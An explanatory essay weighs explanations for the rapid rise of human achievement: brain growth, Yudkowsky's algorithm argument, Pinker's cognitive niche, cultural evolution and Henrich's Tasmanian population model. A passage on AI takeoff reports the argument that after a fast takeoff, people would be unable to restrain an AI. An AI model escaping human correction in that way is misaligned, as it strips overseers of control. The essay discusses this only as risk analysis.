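# Why human intelligence paid off so fast: brain size, culture and language, and better methods of reasoning

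## What has to be explained: from stone tools to spaceflight

Humans and chimpanzees descend from a common ancestor that lived about six million years ago. For nearly all the time since, the human line foraged, gathering wild plants and scavenging and hunting animals. Farming is about 10,000 years old and industry about 250. People first walked on the Moon in 1969. Their brains were about the same size as those of the foragers who came before them, and three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. One point of disagreement is whether that difference from chimpanzees is small or large.

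Biologists, archaeologists and economists have tried to explain why the gap in results is so wide, and why most of it opened so late. Some credit intelligence itself and think a somewhat better brain greatly benefits its owner. Others credit culture and language, which let each generation start from what the last one knew. Still others think better methods of reasoning determined how fast progress came.

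### The record

The dates come from genomes, fossils and stone tools, and they do not fully agree. *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (Yoo, Rhie and colleagues, 2025) compared six other ape species with humans and dated the human–chimpanzee split to between 5.5 and 6.3 million years ago. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* (Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve, 2023) dates the first hominins (the human side of the split) to seven million years ago, because the oldest skull assigned to the group, from Chad, is about that old. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* uses 7.43 million years. The shares below assume six million. With the oldest date, they would all be about a fifth smaller, which would make the puzzle slightly harder.

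| Event | Years ago | Share of the time since the split |
|---|---|---|
| Split from chimpanzees | 6,000,000 | 100% |
| First known stone tools | 3,300,000 | 55% |
| Brain begins to grow | 2,000,000 | 33% |
| Brain begins to grow again | 700,000 | 12% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 300,000 | 5% |
| Human niche in Africa begins to widen | 70,000 | 1.2% |
| Farming | 10,000 | 0.17% |
| Writing | 5,300 | 0.09% |
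| Gutenberg's printing press | 575 | 0.01% |
| Industry | 250 | 0.004% |
| Moon landing | 57 | 0.001% |

Stone tools appeared early and then changed little for a very long time. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, begins the sequence at Lomekwi 3, a site in Kenya where someone struck large sharp flakes about 3.3 million years ago. From about 2.9 million years ago, toolmakers knocked simple flakes off a core, a technology archaeologists call the Oldowan. Braun, Palcu Rolier and colleagues (2025), in *Early Oldowan technology thrived during Pliocene environmental change in the Turkana Basin*, excavated three layers at another Kenyan site, dating from 2.75 to 2.44 million years ago. The makers worked in much the same way in all three, although the climate had become drier and less steady. *The evolution of hierarchically structured communication* estimates that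 toolmaking went well over a million years without step-by-step improvement. Hand-axes, which take longer to learn, appeared about 1.75 million years ago.

Those early toolmakers seem to have lacked cumulative culture, which is knowledge and technique that build up over generations beyond what one person could invent. Baking bread depends on it, since no one could breed wheat, work out milling and design an oven in a single lifetime. Key, relying on an analysis of tool complexity by Paige and Perreault, finds evidence that hominins depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, in the last tenth of the time since the split. Cumulative culture could be older, since songs and plant lore don't survive the way stone tools do.

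*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich, 2022) pooled 233 fossils from fourteen earlier studies and found that the brain grew in two long spells. Its volume stayed roughly level until 2.0 million years ago, rose until 1.5 million, stayed level again until about 700,000 years ago, and then rose until about 10,000 years ago. These dates are uncertain, some by several hundred thousand years. Researchers also disagree about how the growth happened. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) allowed for body size and found that brains grew gradually within each species, and faster in later species. Tattersall and colleagues think that most of the increases came with new species. On either account, most of the growth came long after the first stone tools.

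Researchers disagree about when our own species began. *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* dates the first fossils that arguably closely resemble *Homo sapiens* to between 300,000 and 243,000 years ago, at sites in Morocco, South Africa and Ethiopia. *Early hominins from Morocco basal to the Homo sapiens lineage* counts the Moroccan fossils, from Jebel Irhoud, as the earliest members of the species, but Tattersall and colleagues exclude them and date the species from about 230,000 years ago.

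People with brains as large as ours lived in Africa for a very long time before they did anything that looks in hindsight like a step toward spaceflight. The first broad change came about 70,000 years ago, when they began to move into dense forest and desert. Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, matched 479 dated layers from African sites to reconstructions of the climate at each place and time. In 91 of 100 runs, a model in which people's preferred conditions changed over time explained where they lived clearly better than one in which those preferences stayed fixed. About 50,000 years ago, some of these people left Africa and became the main ancestors of everyone now living outside it. Hallett and colleagues doubt that any single invention or sudden gain in mental capacity explains this success.

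### How much larger is a human brain?

Writers on AI sometimes say that human brains are three times the size of a chimpanzee's and sometimes that they are four times the size. Both figures have a basis. Brains rot, but a skull preserves the space that held one, and the volume of that space is a close stand-in for the volume of the brain. Tattersall and colleagues give these averages:

| Group | Average volume | Relative to chimpanzee |
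|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 405 ml | 1.0 |
| Neanderthal | 1,415 ml | 3.5 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 1,499 ml | 3.7 |
| *Homo sapiens*, today | 1,330 ml | 3.3 |

So "three times" is roughly right when comparing living people with living chimpanzees. Tattersall and colleagues report a fourfold increase from the earliest hominins, whose brains were smaller than a chimpanzee's at about 350 ml, to Ice Age humans. González-Forero (2024) writes in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* that brain size tripled over four million years, starting from the australopiths. These were a later group of small-brained hominins, and one of their best-known species averaged 446 ml.

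Differences of a few percent in estimated brain size are weak evidence, because measurement methods can disagree by more than that. For one skull from Java, a cast of the inside displaced 870 ml of water, while a digital measurement gave 959 ml. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours, so volume alone cannot explain why one lineage built rockets and the other died out. Human brains also appear to have shrunk by about 11 percent since the Ice Age, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that brain size determines achievement. Tattersall and colleagues suggest that thinking in symbols needs less tissue than the older kind of thinking did, but this is their own hypothesis.

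Natural selection raises fitness, which in biology means the expected number of surviving descendants, not health or cleverness. A healthy, clever cat that is neutered before it breeds has a fitness of zero. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so a slightly larger brain spreads through a population only if it increases the number of surviving descendants despite the extra energy it needs.

The relevant quantity is therefore the marginal return, the extra benefit from one more unit of an input. The first lamp in a dark room makes a great difference and the tenth makes hardly any, even though ten lamps together are very useful. Likewise, brains grew from 405 to 1,330 ml in a long series of small steps, and the fact that humans eventually reached the Moon does not show how much any one step was worth.

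### Two jumps

The timeline combines two changes that an explanation has to distinguish. The first, over several million years, was from ape-like ancestors to humans with language and complex tools. The second, over about 10,000 years, was from foraging to farming, industry and spaceflight. At 25 years per generation, the first took up to 240,000 generations and the second took about 400.

During the first jump, brains grew, teeth and guts shrank, hands and shoulders changed, tools improved, and at some point people began to talk. Key describes loops in which these changes reinforced one another: sharper tools gave access to better food, better food could fuel a larger brain, and a larger brain could manage harder kinds of foraging. Key calls several of these loops logical conjecture, but if they are even roughly right, it will be very hard to single out one change as the cause of the others.

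Brain volume did not grow during the second jump, and may have fallen. A larger brain therefore cannot be what changed 10,000 years ago, although it may have been necessary for everything that followed. Writing and printing cannot explain the first jump, which was over before either existed. Human biology did keep changing in other ways during the second jump. Key mentions that herding peoples evolved the ability to digest milk as adults, and that some West African farmers evolved a blood trait that protects against malaria. The description "the same brains" is therefore only a rough statement about brain volume.

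Could one explanation still cover both? Perhaps. Suppose that people acquired some single ability late in the first jump, with language the obvious candidate, and that its benefits compounded slowly from a small base. The second jump would then be a late stretch of the same curve. Anyone who takes this view owes an account of the delay, which was some 290,000 years if the ability is as old as the species and 60,000 if it arrived when the human niche began to widen. (A steadier climate after the Ice Age may explain part of it.)

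The two jumps also brought different kinds of benefits. The benefit of the first was more descendants, and its early effect was a larger population. Population rose during the second too, but over the last century or so wealth has grown faster than population, and some achievements, such as landing on the Moon, don't increase anyone's reproductive fitness.

### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) tries to describe both jumps on one scale. He treats history as a few long periods, or growth modes, in each of which some quantity doubles at a steady pace. For the last two million years, that quantity is world product, the value of everything people produce. Nobody measured world product before modern times, so the older figures are based on population estimates and assume that most people lived near subsistence.

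For the time before humans, Hanson uses the size of the largest animal brain instead. The largest animals doubled in mass about every 70 million years, and brains doubled in size relative to bodies about every 50 million. Together, these rates mean that the largest brain doubled in size every 34 million years.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
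| Hunters | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farmers | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times |

The 6.3 years in the last row is the doubling time that the world economy is approaching in the preferred model, through a slow transition that is still under way. When Hanson wrote, the economy was doubling about every 15 years. A simpler model, which just adds the modes together, gives 15 years for industry, but it needs an extra mode in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries that Hanson finds hard to interpret. Growth has not obviously moved toward the 6.3-year figure. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* puts the doubling that ended in 1995 at 20 years and the next at more than 20.

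The same post instead describes the past as one continuous acceleration. By its figures, world output since the year 0 doubled in 1,000 years, then in 600, 200, 100 and 40, with no periods of steady pace between sudden changes. Hanson tested a smooth curve of this kind and found an average error of 10 percent, against 1.7 percent for the preferred sequence of modes. But the sequence ought to fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a simple accelerating curve has two or three. The data are also thin, with 54 points for two million years. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson calls the figures for the animal, forager and early farming eras "pretty poor".

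Even if the modes are real, they describe the record without explaining it. In his essay *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing* (2004), Hanson says that nobody knows exactly what made the growth rates change. Any explanation also has to account for the essay's claim that language, fire, writing, cities and the printing press did not start modes of their own, because each was part of the growth in its period and did not raise the rate.

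People disagree about which changes belong on the list. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that farming "sets too low a standard" to be listed with the arrival of human brains. He was reasoning mainly from the arrival of human brains, while Hanson was reasoning from a series of changes that includes both.

They were arguing about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, which people call fast or slow depending on its length. People who study AI risk care about the human record because a similar jump in AI, if it came fast, would leave little time to adjust or to notice and correct mistakes. Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that after a fast takeoff, plans that rely on people reacting to the AI and restraining it would be unlikely to work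 for long.

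## The case that individual intelligence pays heavily

Yudkowsky thinks humans outdid chimpanzees largely because human brains run better algorithms, meaning the procedures that a brain's wiring carries out, as distinct from the brain's size. He also thinks these algorithms did not become much harder to improve as they got better. Natural selection works blindly, by preserving random mutations that happen to help, yet it kept producing improvements all the way from apes to humans. If he is right, anyone who could improve minds on purpose might also expect large gains, which is why the argument matters to people who worry about a fast takeoff.

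### What a forager gains by thinking

Almost everything an animal eats, apart from fruit, is part of another organism that does better by keeping it. Prey evolve speed and armour, plants evolve poisons, and the animals that eat them evolve ways round these defences. Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), argues that humans gained a huge advantage in this race by reasoning about cause and effect. People can invent a trap, or a way to get the poison out of a root, within one lifetime, while the prey and the plant can respond only by evolving over many generations. A niche is roughly the way a species makes its living, and Pinker calls this one the "cognitive niche", a term he takes from John Tooby and Irven DeVore.

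Pinker cites the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö, a people of the Amazon, hunted armadillos. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance. They burned old termite nest there, because it gives off heavy smoke, and blocked any other exits that smoke came out of. Then they put their ears to the ground and dug where they heard movement. On one hunt they dug several holes without finding the armadillo, so a man twirled a knotted vine down the burrow while the others listened for the knot. He then laid the vine along the ground to measure where to dig, and they found the animal. They had learned some of these methods from their elders and improvised the rest.

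Pinker suggests that this way of life began with hominins, rather than some other animal, because several traits had already made intelligence unusually useful to them. They walked upright and had grasping hands, so they could make the tools they thought of. They ate some meat, which takes more intelligence to get than leaves, and they lived in groups, where they could learn from one another. Across animal species, greater intelligence goes with larger brains, meat-eating, larger groups and longer childhoods. But there is only one human species to study, so nobody can test statistically which of these mattered most.

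Pinker argues that know-how, cooperation and language each make the other two more valuable. Someone who teaches a neighbour to fish still knows how to fish, so people can trade knowledge at little loss to themselves, and language makes the trade easier. Unlike those who credit culture, Pinker claims that ordinary natural selection built the abilities themselves, because they helped the people who had them. He sees no need to give cultural evolution a leading part in shaping the mind.

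The theory predicts that many genes affecting intelligence, language or social life will show signs of past selection. Pinker cites a few that do, including FOXP2 and ASPM. Damage to FOXP2 causes problems with speech and grammar, and damage to ASPM causes an abnormally small brain. Such signs are evidence that changes in these genes once raised fitness, but they don't show how much a slightly better brain raised fitness.

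The cognitive niche explains the first jump better than the second. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought that foragers had far more brainpower than they could use, and concluded that a higher intelligence had guided human evolution. Pinker replies that foraging takes a lot of reasoning, and that people can apply abilities that evolved for one purpose to another. They talk about changes in time and ownership as if things were moving from place to place. But Pinker stresses how unnatural science is. In most times and places, people counted exactly only up to two, and their untaught ideas about motion resemble medieval physics. The abilities that made people good hunters were therefore not enough for science or modern government until people learned to use them in new ways.

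### Why growing brains suggest high returns

Yudkowsky's argument from brain size starts from the fact that a human brain uses about 20 percent of the body's energy, which could go to something else, such as fighting infection. If shifting a little of that energy to the immune system produced more surviving descendants, selection would favour people with smaller brains and stronger immunity until the marginal return on energy was about the same in both places.

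Suppose a mutation improves the brain's wiring so that it can do the same work with 19 percent of the body's energy. The species could evolve a smaller brain and keep the saved energy, or use that energy, and perhaps more, for extra thinking. If its members can already outwit every deer they meet, further thinking gains them little and the brain should shrink. But hominin brains grew, so Yudkowsky concludes that better thinking must have kept raising fitness and that extra brain tissue must have kept improving thinking.

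Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When something becomes cheaper to use, people may use so much more of it that they spend more in total. More efficient lamps, for example, can raise a household's spending on light. In *New report*, the forum post that announced the paper, Yudkowsky treats brain growth only as evidence that the marginal return on brain size rose, presumably because of better wiring, and not as a measure of how much cleverer a larger brain is.

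A simple model, which is not Yudkowsky's own, makes the reasoning easier to check. Let *b* be the size of the brain. Suppose that its benefit to fitness is *a·b^g* and its cost is *c·b*. Here *a* is the value of the brain's work, *c* is the cost of each unit of tissue, and *g* is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how quickly returns diminish. The lower *g* is, the less each extra unit adds. The best size is the one at which one more unit adds exactly as much as it costs:

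*a·g·b^(g−1) = c*, which gives *b\* = (a·g/c)^(1/(1−g))*

With *g* = 0.5, a brain four times as large brings twice the benefit, and the best brain size is proportional to the square of *a/c*. For the best size to grow by a factor of 3.5, *a/c* has to rise by a factor of only about 1.9. Other values of *g* give quite different results.

| *g* | Benefit from doubling the brain | Rise in *a/c* needed for a brain 3.5 times as large |
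|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 1.9 times |
| 0.8 | 1.74 times | 1.3 times |

So the growth of the brain alone cannot show whether the underlying change was large or small. But if better wiring was the cause, the growth does limit how steeply returns on brain size could have diminished. In this formula, making every gram of tissue more efficient always increases the best size. With *g* = 0.5, the improvement from 20 to 19 percent increases it by about 5 percent. If each doubling of the brain added the same fixed benefit, greater efficiency would leave the best size unchanged, and the brain would shrink only if returns diminished faster still. Yudkowsky's inference is therefore sound but modest: returns diminished less steeply than they would with a fixed benefit per doubling.

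The formula also shows the argument's greatest weakness, which is that only the ratio *a/c* matters and many things besides wiring could have changed it. Better food or cooking makes energy easier to get, which lowers *c*. With *g* = 0.5, a 47 percent fall in *c* would make the best brain 3.5 times as large with no improvement in the wiring. A richer culture raises *a*, because a brain that can learn is worth more when there is more to learn. Three separate changes that each raised *a/c* by 23 percent would also be enough.

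A longer life is another possible explanation. Pinker cites the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan's figures showing that hunter-gatherer men eat more than they produce until they are 18 and produce the most at 32. Econlib (2005) quotes the economist Arthur Robson, who argued that hunter-gatherers could not possibly recoup this investment in children if they died at the rate chimpanzees do. A lower death rate would therefore have made a large, slow-maturing brain more useful over a lifetime, even if it worked no better than before.

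*The origins of human cumulative culture* goes further and reverses the usual order of cause and effect. It proposes that hominins came to depend on knowledge they passed on to one another, and that this dependence selected for better brains. *Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* describes a possible loop in which people changed their surroundings, the new surroundings favoured new abilities, and those abilities led to further changes. Either process would cause brain size to increase over generations.

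Another of Yudkowsky's reasons for crediting algorithms is that the size of an organ can evolve quickly. If making an australopith brain four times larger were enough to produce a human, the change should have taken much less time than it did. This is a good reason to think that the wiring changed as well. But it assumes that a larger brain's benefits would have outweighed its drawbacks early on. If food was too scarce or there was too little to learn, brains would have stayed small even if they could easily have evolved to be larger.

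He also admits that the argument is little help in estimating amounts, partly because it combines the question of how much better a larger brain thinks with the question of how many more descendants better thinking brings. The value of *g* depends on both. An engineer designing a mind cares only about the first, and fossils cannot separate the two.

The shrinking of human brains since the Ice Age fits less well with large returns to individual intelligence. Yudkowsky infers, partly from the size of Neanderthal brains, that there has been no strong selection for larger brains recently. He allows that returns may have levelled off enough for more efficient brains to become smaller. A reader of *New report* objected that difficult births could have limited head size even while selection for intelligence was strong. In either case, the evidence for rising returns comes from the first jump.

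### How fast helpful mutations spread

Brain size is a crude guide to how well a brain works, so Yudkowsky also argues from the mathematics of selection. Suppose carriers of a new mutation leave on average 1 + *s* surviving descendants for every one that other people leave. When *s* is small, a single new copy has a chance of about 2*s* of spreading to the whole population. Otherwise it dies out by chance, usually while only a few people carry it. If it spreads, the process takes about 2·ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the size of the population and ln is the natural logarithm.

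An advantage of 3 percent in a population of 500,000 has a 2 × 0.03, or 6 percent, chance of spreading. The natural logarithm of 500,000 is 13.1, so spreading takes 2 × 13.1 / 0.03, or about 875 generations. The table compares this with smaller advantages, using 25 years for a generation and 240,000 generations for the first jump.

| Advantage *s* | Chance of spreading | Generations | Years | How many fit end to end in the first jump |
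|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 6% | 875 | 22,000 | 274 |
| 0.3% | 0.6% | 8,750 | 219,000 | 27 |
| 0.03% | 0.06% | 87,500 | 2.2 million | 2 |

Population size has little effect on how long an advantageous mutation takes to spread, because the time grows only with the logarithm of the population. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage takes 875 generations to spread in a population of 500,000 and 614 in a population of 10,000. The size of the advantage matters a great deal. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage has to arise about 17 times, on average, before one copy spreads, while one with a 0.3 percent advantage has to arise about 170 times.

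Yudkowsky infers that the advantage from each new mutation cannot have collapsed as brains improved. If it had fallen from 3 percent to 0.03 percent, a single mutation would have needed more than two million years to spread, and the evolution of intelligence would have nearly stopped. The fossils show no such slowdown. He notes that going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He concedes that these species are arbitrary markers, but skull measurements also count against a slowdown. Püschel and colleagues found that brain size increased faster in later species.

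Many mutations can spread at the same time, but some can spread only after others have. If mutation B helps only people who already have mutation A, A must become common before selection favours B. Yudkowsky calls the number of steps that must happen one after another "serial depth". Serial depth limits how far selection can redesign an organ in a given time, however strong the selection is. He thinks this is why a human brain still looks much like an enlarged chimpanzee brain.

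Yudkowsky discusses two ways the gains could have become harder to find without the fossils showing it. The first is that selection on brains became stronger. Once people compete mainly by thinking, differences in thinking have more influence on who leaves descendants. Yudkowsky considers a thousandfold increase in selection on brains after *Homo erectus*, which would make the progress of the last 1.8 million years less impressive because so much selection went into it. He answers that so much selection must have made human minds vastly better than chimpanzee minds. Heavy selection, sharply falling gains in fitness and only a small difference between the two species are not consistent with one another. That seems right, but then humans may owe their intelligence to an unusual amount of selection rather than to unusually easy improvements.

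The objection from sexual selection is harder to answer. Suppose that an early mutation made its carriers 3 percent better at solving problems, and that this brought them 3 percent more descendants. A later mutation made its carriers only 1 percent better, but by then people preferred the cleverest mates, so it also brought 3 percent more descendants. Both mutations have the same *s* and spread at the same speed, although the second improved problem-solving only a third as much. Yudkowsky accepts that any such effect should lower our estimate of how much each mutation improved thinking. He notes that a machine working on a problem in biology gets no disproportionate benefit from being slightly cleverer than its neighbours.

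*The evolution of language by sexual selection* argues that the effect was large, because human intelligence goes far beyond what life on the savannah required and differs too much from that of other apes for natural selection alone to explain. Pinker considers runaway sexual selection unnecessary as a main cause, since reasoning, cooperation and language are so plainly useful. The armadillo hunt supports Pinker on usefulness, but it does not show how much of the advantage came from food and how much from mates or rivals. Yudkowsky's conclusion about AI depends on gains in thinking, but *s* counts descendants, so the mathematics gives a minimum only for gains in fitness.

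He has another argument that does not depend on timing. If intelligence became steadily harder to improve, the leading species should have slowed down and others should have caught up. Many species are poisonous, for example, and none has far better poison than all the rest. Chimpanzees have not caught up, but they may never have faced the same selection, in which case we should not expect them to. Neanderthals were much closer to us, and they were alive for most of our history. Humans have lacked a near rival only recently, and extinction may explain that better than returns on intelligence do.

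### More minds, larger minds or better minds

A fixed amount of computing power could be used to run more minds, faster minds, larger minds or better-designed ones. Yudkowsky ranks these options as "quantity < (size, speed) < quality". He expects the least from adding minds and the most from improving their design, and he does not rank size against speed.

Speed is more useful than quantity because some work has to happen in order. A hundred people working for one year cannot always match ten people working for ten years, since the later discoveries may depend on the earlier ones. A fast processor can also do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible.

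The argument for brain size is similar. A computer split into ten parts that can exchange only a little information can never do better than the whole machine, and on many problems it does much worse. Yudkowsky therefore doubts that ten times as many researchers with brains one-fifth the size would be an improvement, although they would have twice as much brain tissue in total. He expects researchers with brains four times as large to achieve much more than four times as many ordinary researchers would. He admits to "considerable handwaving" here, and nobody has been able to run the experiment.

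He puts design first because no number of chimpanzees could do the intellectual work of one human. Chess computers show how much design can matter. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed 11.8 billion operations a second and had a rating of about 2,700. Deep Rybka 3, a later program, reached 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power. A player with that advantage in rating can expect to score about 95 percent of the points. But chess is a narrow task, and people had spent decades improving the programs, so the example doesn't show that design matters more than size in a general mind.

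The ranking compares what each option achieves with the same computing power and leaves out the work of finding a better design. Another reader of *New report* pointed out that copying a mind could remain much easier than building a larger or better one. In that case, a sensible investor might buy more copies even though each copy added less. Hanson has modelled a similar future, in which people scan human brains and run many copies as software. When Yudkowsky complained that the model left out larger and better minds, Hanson replied that leaving something out of a model does not mean thinking it negligible.

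Differences among people also provide evidence. John von Neumann, a mathematician who also did major work in physics and computing, had a brain that did not look much larger than average, yet he achieved far more than twice as much as an average scientist. Yudkowsky concludes that something other than brain size can make a very large difference. In the general population, the correlation between brain size and IQ is about 0.3, so size accounts for roughly 9 percent of the variation in scores. Even that correlation may partly reflect childhood nutrition or disease, which can affect both brain size and IQ.

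Von Neumann is good evidence that great achievement does not require a giant brain. He is poor evidence about what it does require, because he was one man, famous for his extraordinary results, who had excellent teachers and centuries of mathematics to build on. A modest lead in ability can also produce a much larger lead in discoveries, since whoever solves a problem first gets the credit. Yudkowsky mentions that von Neumann had only one child, so brilliance does not guarantee reproductive success.

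Yudkowsky also uses von Neumann to argue that humanity as a whole thinks inefficiently. Seven billion people, with 100 billion neurons each, 1,000 connections per neuron and 100 signals a second, come to roughly 10^26 operations a second. Von Neumann's brain was about the usual size, so that much brain tissue could in principle do at least as much as seven billion von Neumanns who could read one another's minds. Human civilisation achieves much less because most people do no research, and researchers sleep, do paperwork and spend years learning what others already know. If one person in 1,000 does research for a quarter of the week and spends half of that time on the problem itself, only 1/8,000 of humanity's computing power goes to research. Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded AI project could buy as much computing power as human science uses.

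The weakness of this calculation is that it counts brain operations but leaves out the knowledge and tools that make them productive. The blog post *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) makes a similar objection to Yudkowsky, arguing that he ignores cultural evolution when he treats human engineers as a fixed quantity. Engineers' genes have hardly changed in a century, but their education, machines and software have improved enormously. Yudkowsky is right to count years of schooling as duplicated work, but hardly anyone could do research without them.

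## The case that culture and language did most of the work

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich doubts that clever individuals explain human success. In *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, Clarke and Heyes (2016) summarize his view that people can live almost anywhere because of the tools and social arrangements that cumulative culture has produced, not because each person is so rational. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Michael Muthukrishna hold much the same view, as does the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who compares culture to a ratchet because it moves forward without slipping back. On this view, people succeed by inheriting know-how that earlier generations tested and that nobody could work out alone.

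*Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) describes how foragers in Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, made bone-tipped arrows. The work took 14 steps, four kinds of wood, six other materials and seven tools, four of them made only for this purpose. A small mistake in straightening the wood or attaching the feathers could spoil the arrow. Henrich thinks that improvising, as Pinker's armadillo hunters did at the burrow, soon stops producing improvements, because within a few generations a group has adopted most of those that ordinary experience suggests and the rest are hard to figure out. After that, progress comes mainly from lucky errors and occasional experiments that other people notice and copy.

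### How culture could make brains grow

According to the cultural brain hypothesis, brains evolved to acquire and store useful knowledge, whether an animal discovers it alone or learns it from others. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) describes how this could have started a feedback loop in human ancestors. The more a group knows, the more its members gain by learning well from one another. Selection then favours larger brains, which can store more, and the group's knowledge grows further. Knowledge also helps the group get more food, which supports a larger group with more people worth copying.

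The loop is hard to start, because being good at copying helps little when nobody knows anything worth copying. Boyd and Richerson argue that this is why many animals have some culture but hardly any have cumulative culture.

Muthukrishna and colleagues simulated the process to find out what it requires. They began with 50 groups of ten individuals, all of whom learned alone, and ran the simulation for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years. Each individual inherited a brain size and a tendency to learn alone or from others, with occasional mutations. Brain size limited how much an individual could know. A larger brain raised the risk of dying before reproducing, and knowledge lowered it. Without any knowledge, an individual with a brain of size 50 had a 25 percent chance of dying before reproducing, and one with a brain of size 100 was certain to. The researchers counted a species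 as having cumulative culture if one of its members, learning alone, had less than a 0.1 percent chance of reaching the species' average level of knowledge.

Few simulated species got that far. Learners had to keep close to 100 percent of what their teachers knew, though about 85 percent was enough when everyone started out as a copier. The ancestors also had to be fairly inventive, since copiers need something to copy, but not so good at learning alone that copying brought no advantage. So even in this theory, individual intelligence plays an important part early in the first jump.

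Knowledge also had to save enough lives to offset the burden of the brains that held it, and it had to give its owners more offspring than others, but only slightly more. When the most knowledgeable individuals had most of the offspring, groups came to consist of similar, large-brained animals that learned alone, and these groups often died out.

Some of the results resemble data from real animals. The correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72 among simulated species that relied mainly on copying, and it is between 0.48 and 0.61 in living primates. The match for childhood is poor. Brain size had a correlation of only 0.17 with the length of the extra learning period in the simulation, while its correlation with the length of the juvenile period in primates is 0.61. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that their extra period is closer to adolescence than to the whole of childhood.

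The simulation shows that the loop could work, but it assumes that larger brains hold more knowledge and that knowledge saves lives. *Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* cites studies of primates, whales and dolphins in which larger brains correlated with more learning from others and larger groups. These correlations would also appear if brains had first grown for some other reason and then made copying easier.

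The hypothesis extends to the second jump more naturally than an explanation based on individual intelligence does. Difficult births may have stopped brains from growing, but Muthukrishna and colleagues note that knowledge could keep building up if people specialised, went to school and spent longer learning before having children.

### How a small population can lose a skill

Knowledge builds up only if it survives copying. Henrich's 2004 model works out when it does. Suppose that *N* people are learning to make fishing nets, and each copies the best net-maker of the previous generation. Most do worse than the master, because watching someone work doesn't reveal everything that person knows. A few do better, through luck or experiment. Henrich draws the learners' skills from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. The most common result is *α* below the master's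 skill, and *β* measures how widely the results spread. The average skill then changes in each generation by

*−α + β·(0.577 + ln N)*

For a skill with *α* = 8 and *β* = 1, the best of 800 learners is about 6.68 points above the average, because ln 800 = 6.68. Those who copy the best learner end up on average 7.42 points below that learner, which is 8 minus 0.577, so the next generation is about 0.74 points worse on average. With 4,000 learners, the best is 8.29 points above the average, and the next generation is 0.87 points better.

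The skill holds steady when the change is zero, which gives a critical population of

*N\* = e^(α/β − 0.577)*

| Difficulty (*α/β*) | Learners needed | Change per generation, 4,000 learners | Change per generation, 800 learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 230 | +2.87 | +1.26 |
| 7 | 620 | +1.87 | +0.26 |
| 8 | 1,670 | +0.87 | −0.74 |
| 9 | 4,550 | −0.13 | −1.74 |

With *β* = 1, as assumed here, each extra point of difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7. A shrinking population can therefore lose its hardest skills while still improving its easier ones.

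In this form of the model, skills rise or fall indefinitely. The tutorial *Model 9*, by Alex Mesoudi, who studies cultural evolution at the University of Exeter, calls this unrealistic and suggests making copying harder as skills improve. Skills would then stop improving at the highest level the population can sustain. If *α* rises in proportion to skill and *β* stays fixed, increasing the number of learners from 800 to 8,000 raises that level by only about 32 percent. Population growth would then be a weak explanation for the second jump unless it also changed how people learned or invented.

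### The Tasmanian case

Henrich built the model to explain a puzzle in the archaeology of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, rising seas covered the land bridge and left them 200 km from the mainland. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had about 24 kinds of tools. Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, fishing spears and spear-throwers.

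The Tasmanians seem to have lost some skills. At a site called Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago. By 4,000 years ago, there were fifteen. Bone tools then disappeared, and so did fish bones. European visitors reported that Tasmanians were disgusted by the idea of eating fish.

Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians at European contact. Leaving out children, older people and whichever sex did not practise a given skill, he gets about 800 learners. According to the table, 800 learners can sustain a skill of difficulty 7 but not one of difficulty 8. Tasmanians could therefore have lost skills without becoming less intelligent. Henrich rejects the idea that the cold made the missing tools useless, because the people of Tierra del Fuego lived in a similar climate and had bows, nets and barbed fishing spears. There were at least twice as many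 Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they kept in touch with larger groups to the north.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, reject both the model and this account of Tasmania. They say that bone points are the only artefact the Tasmanians are known to have given up, and that these were easy to make by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. After giving them up, Tasmanians still wove baskets, built seaworthy bark canoes, mined ochre and performed many songs and dances. If they could pass on these skills, it is hard to believe that bone points had become too difficult to make. The fish evidence is also uncertain, since Henrich mentions a suggestion that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals.

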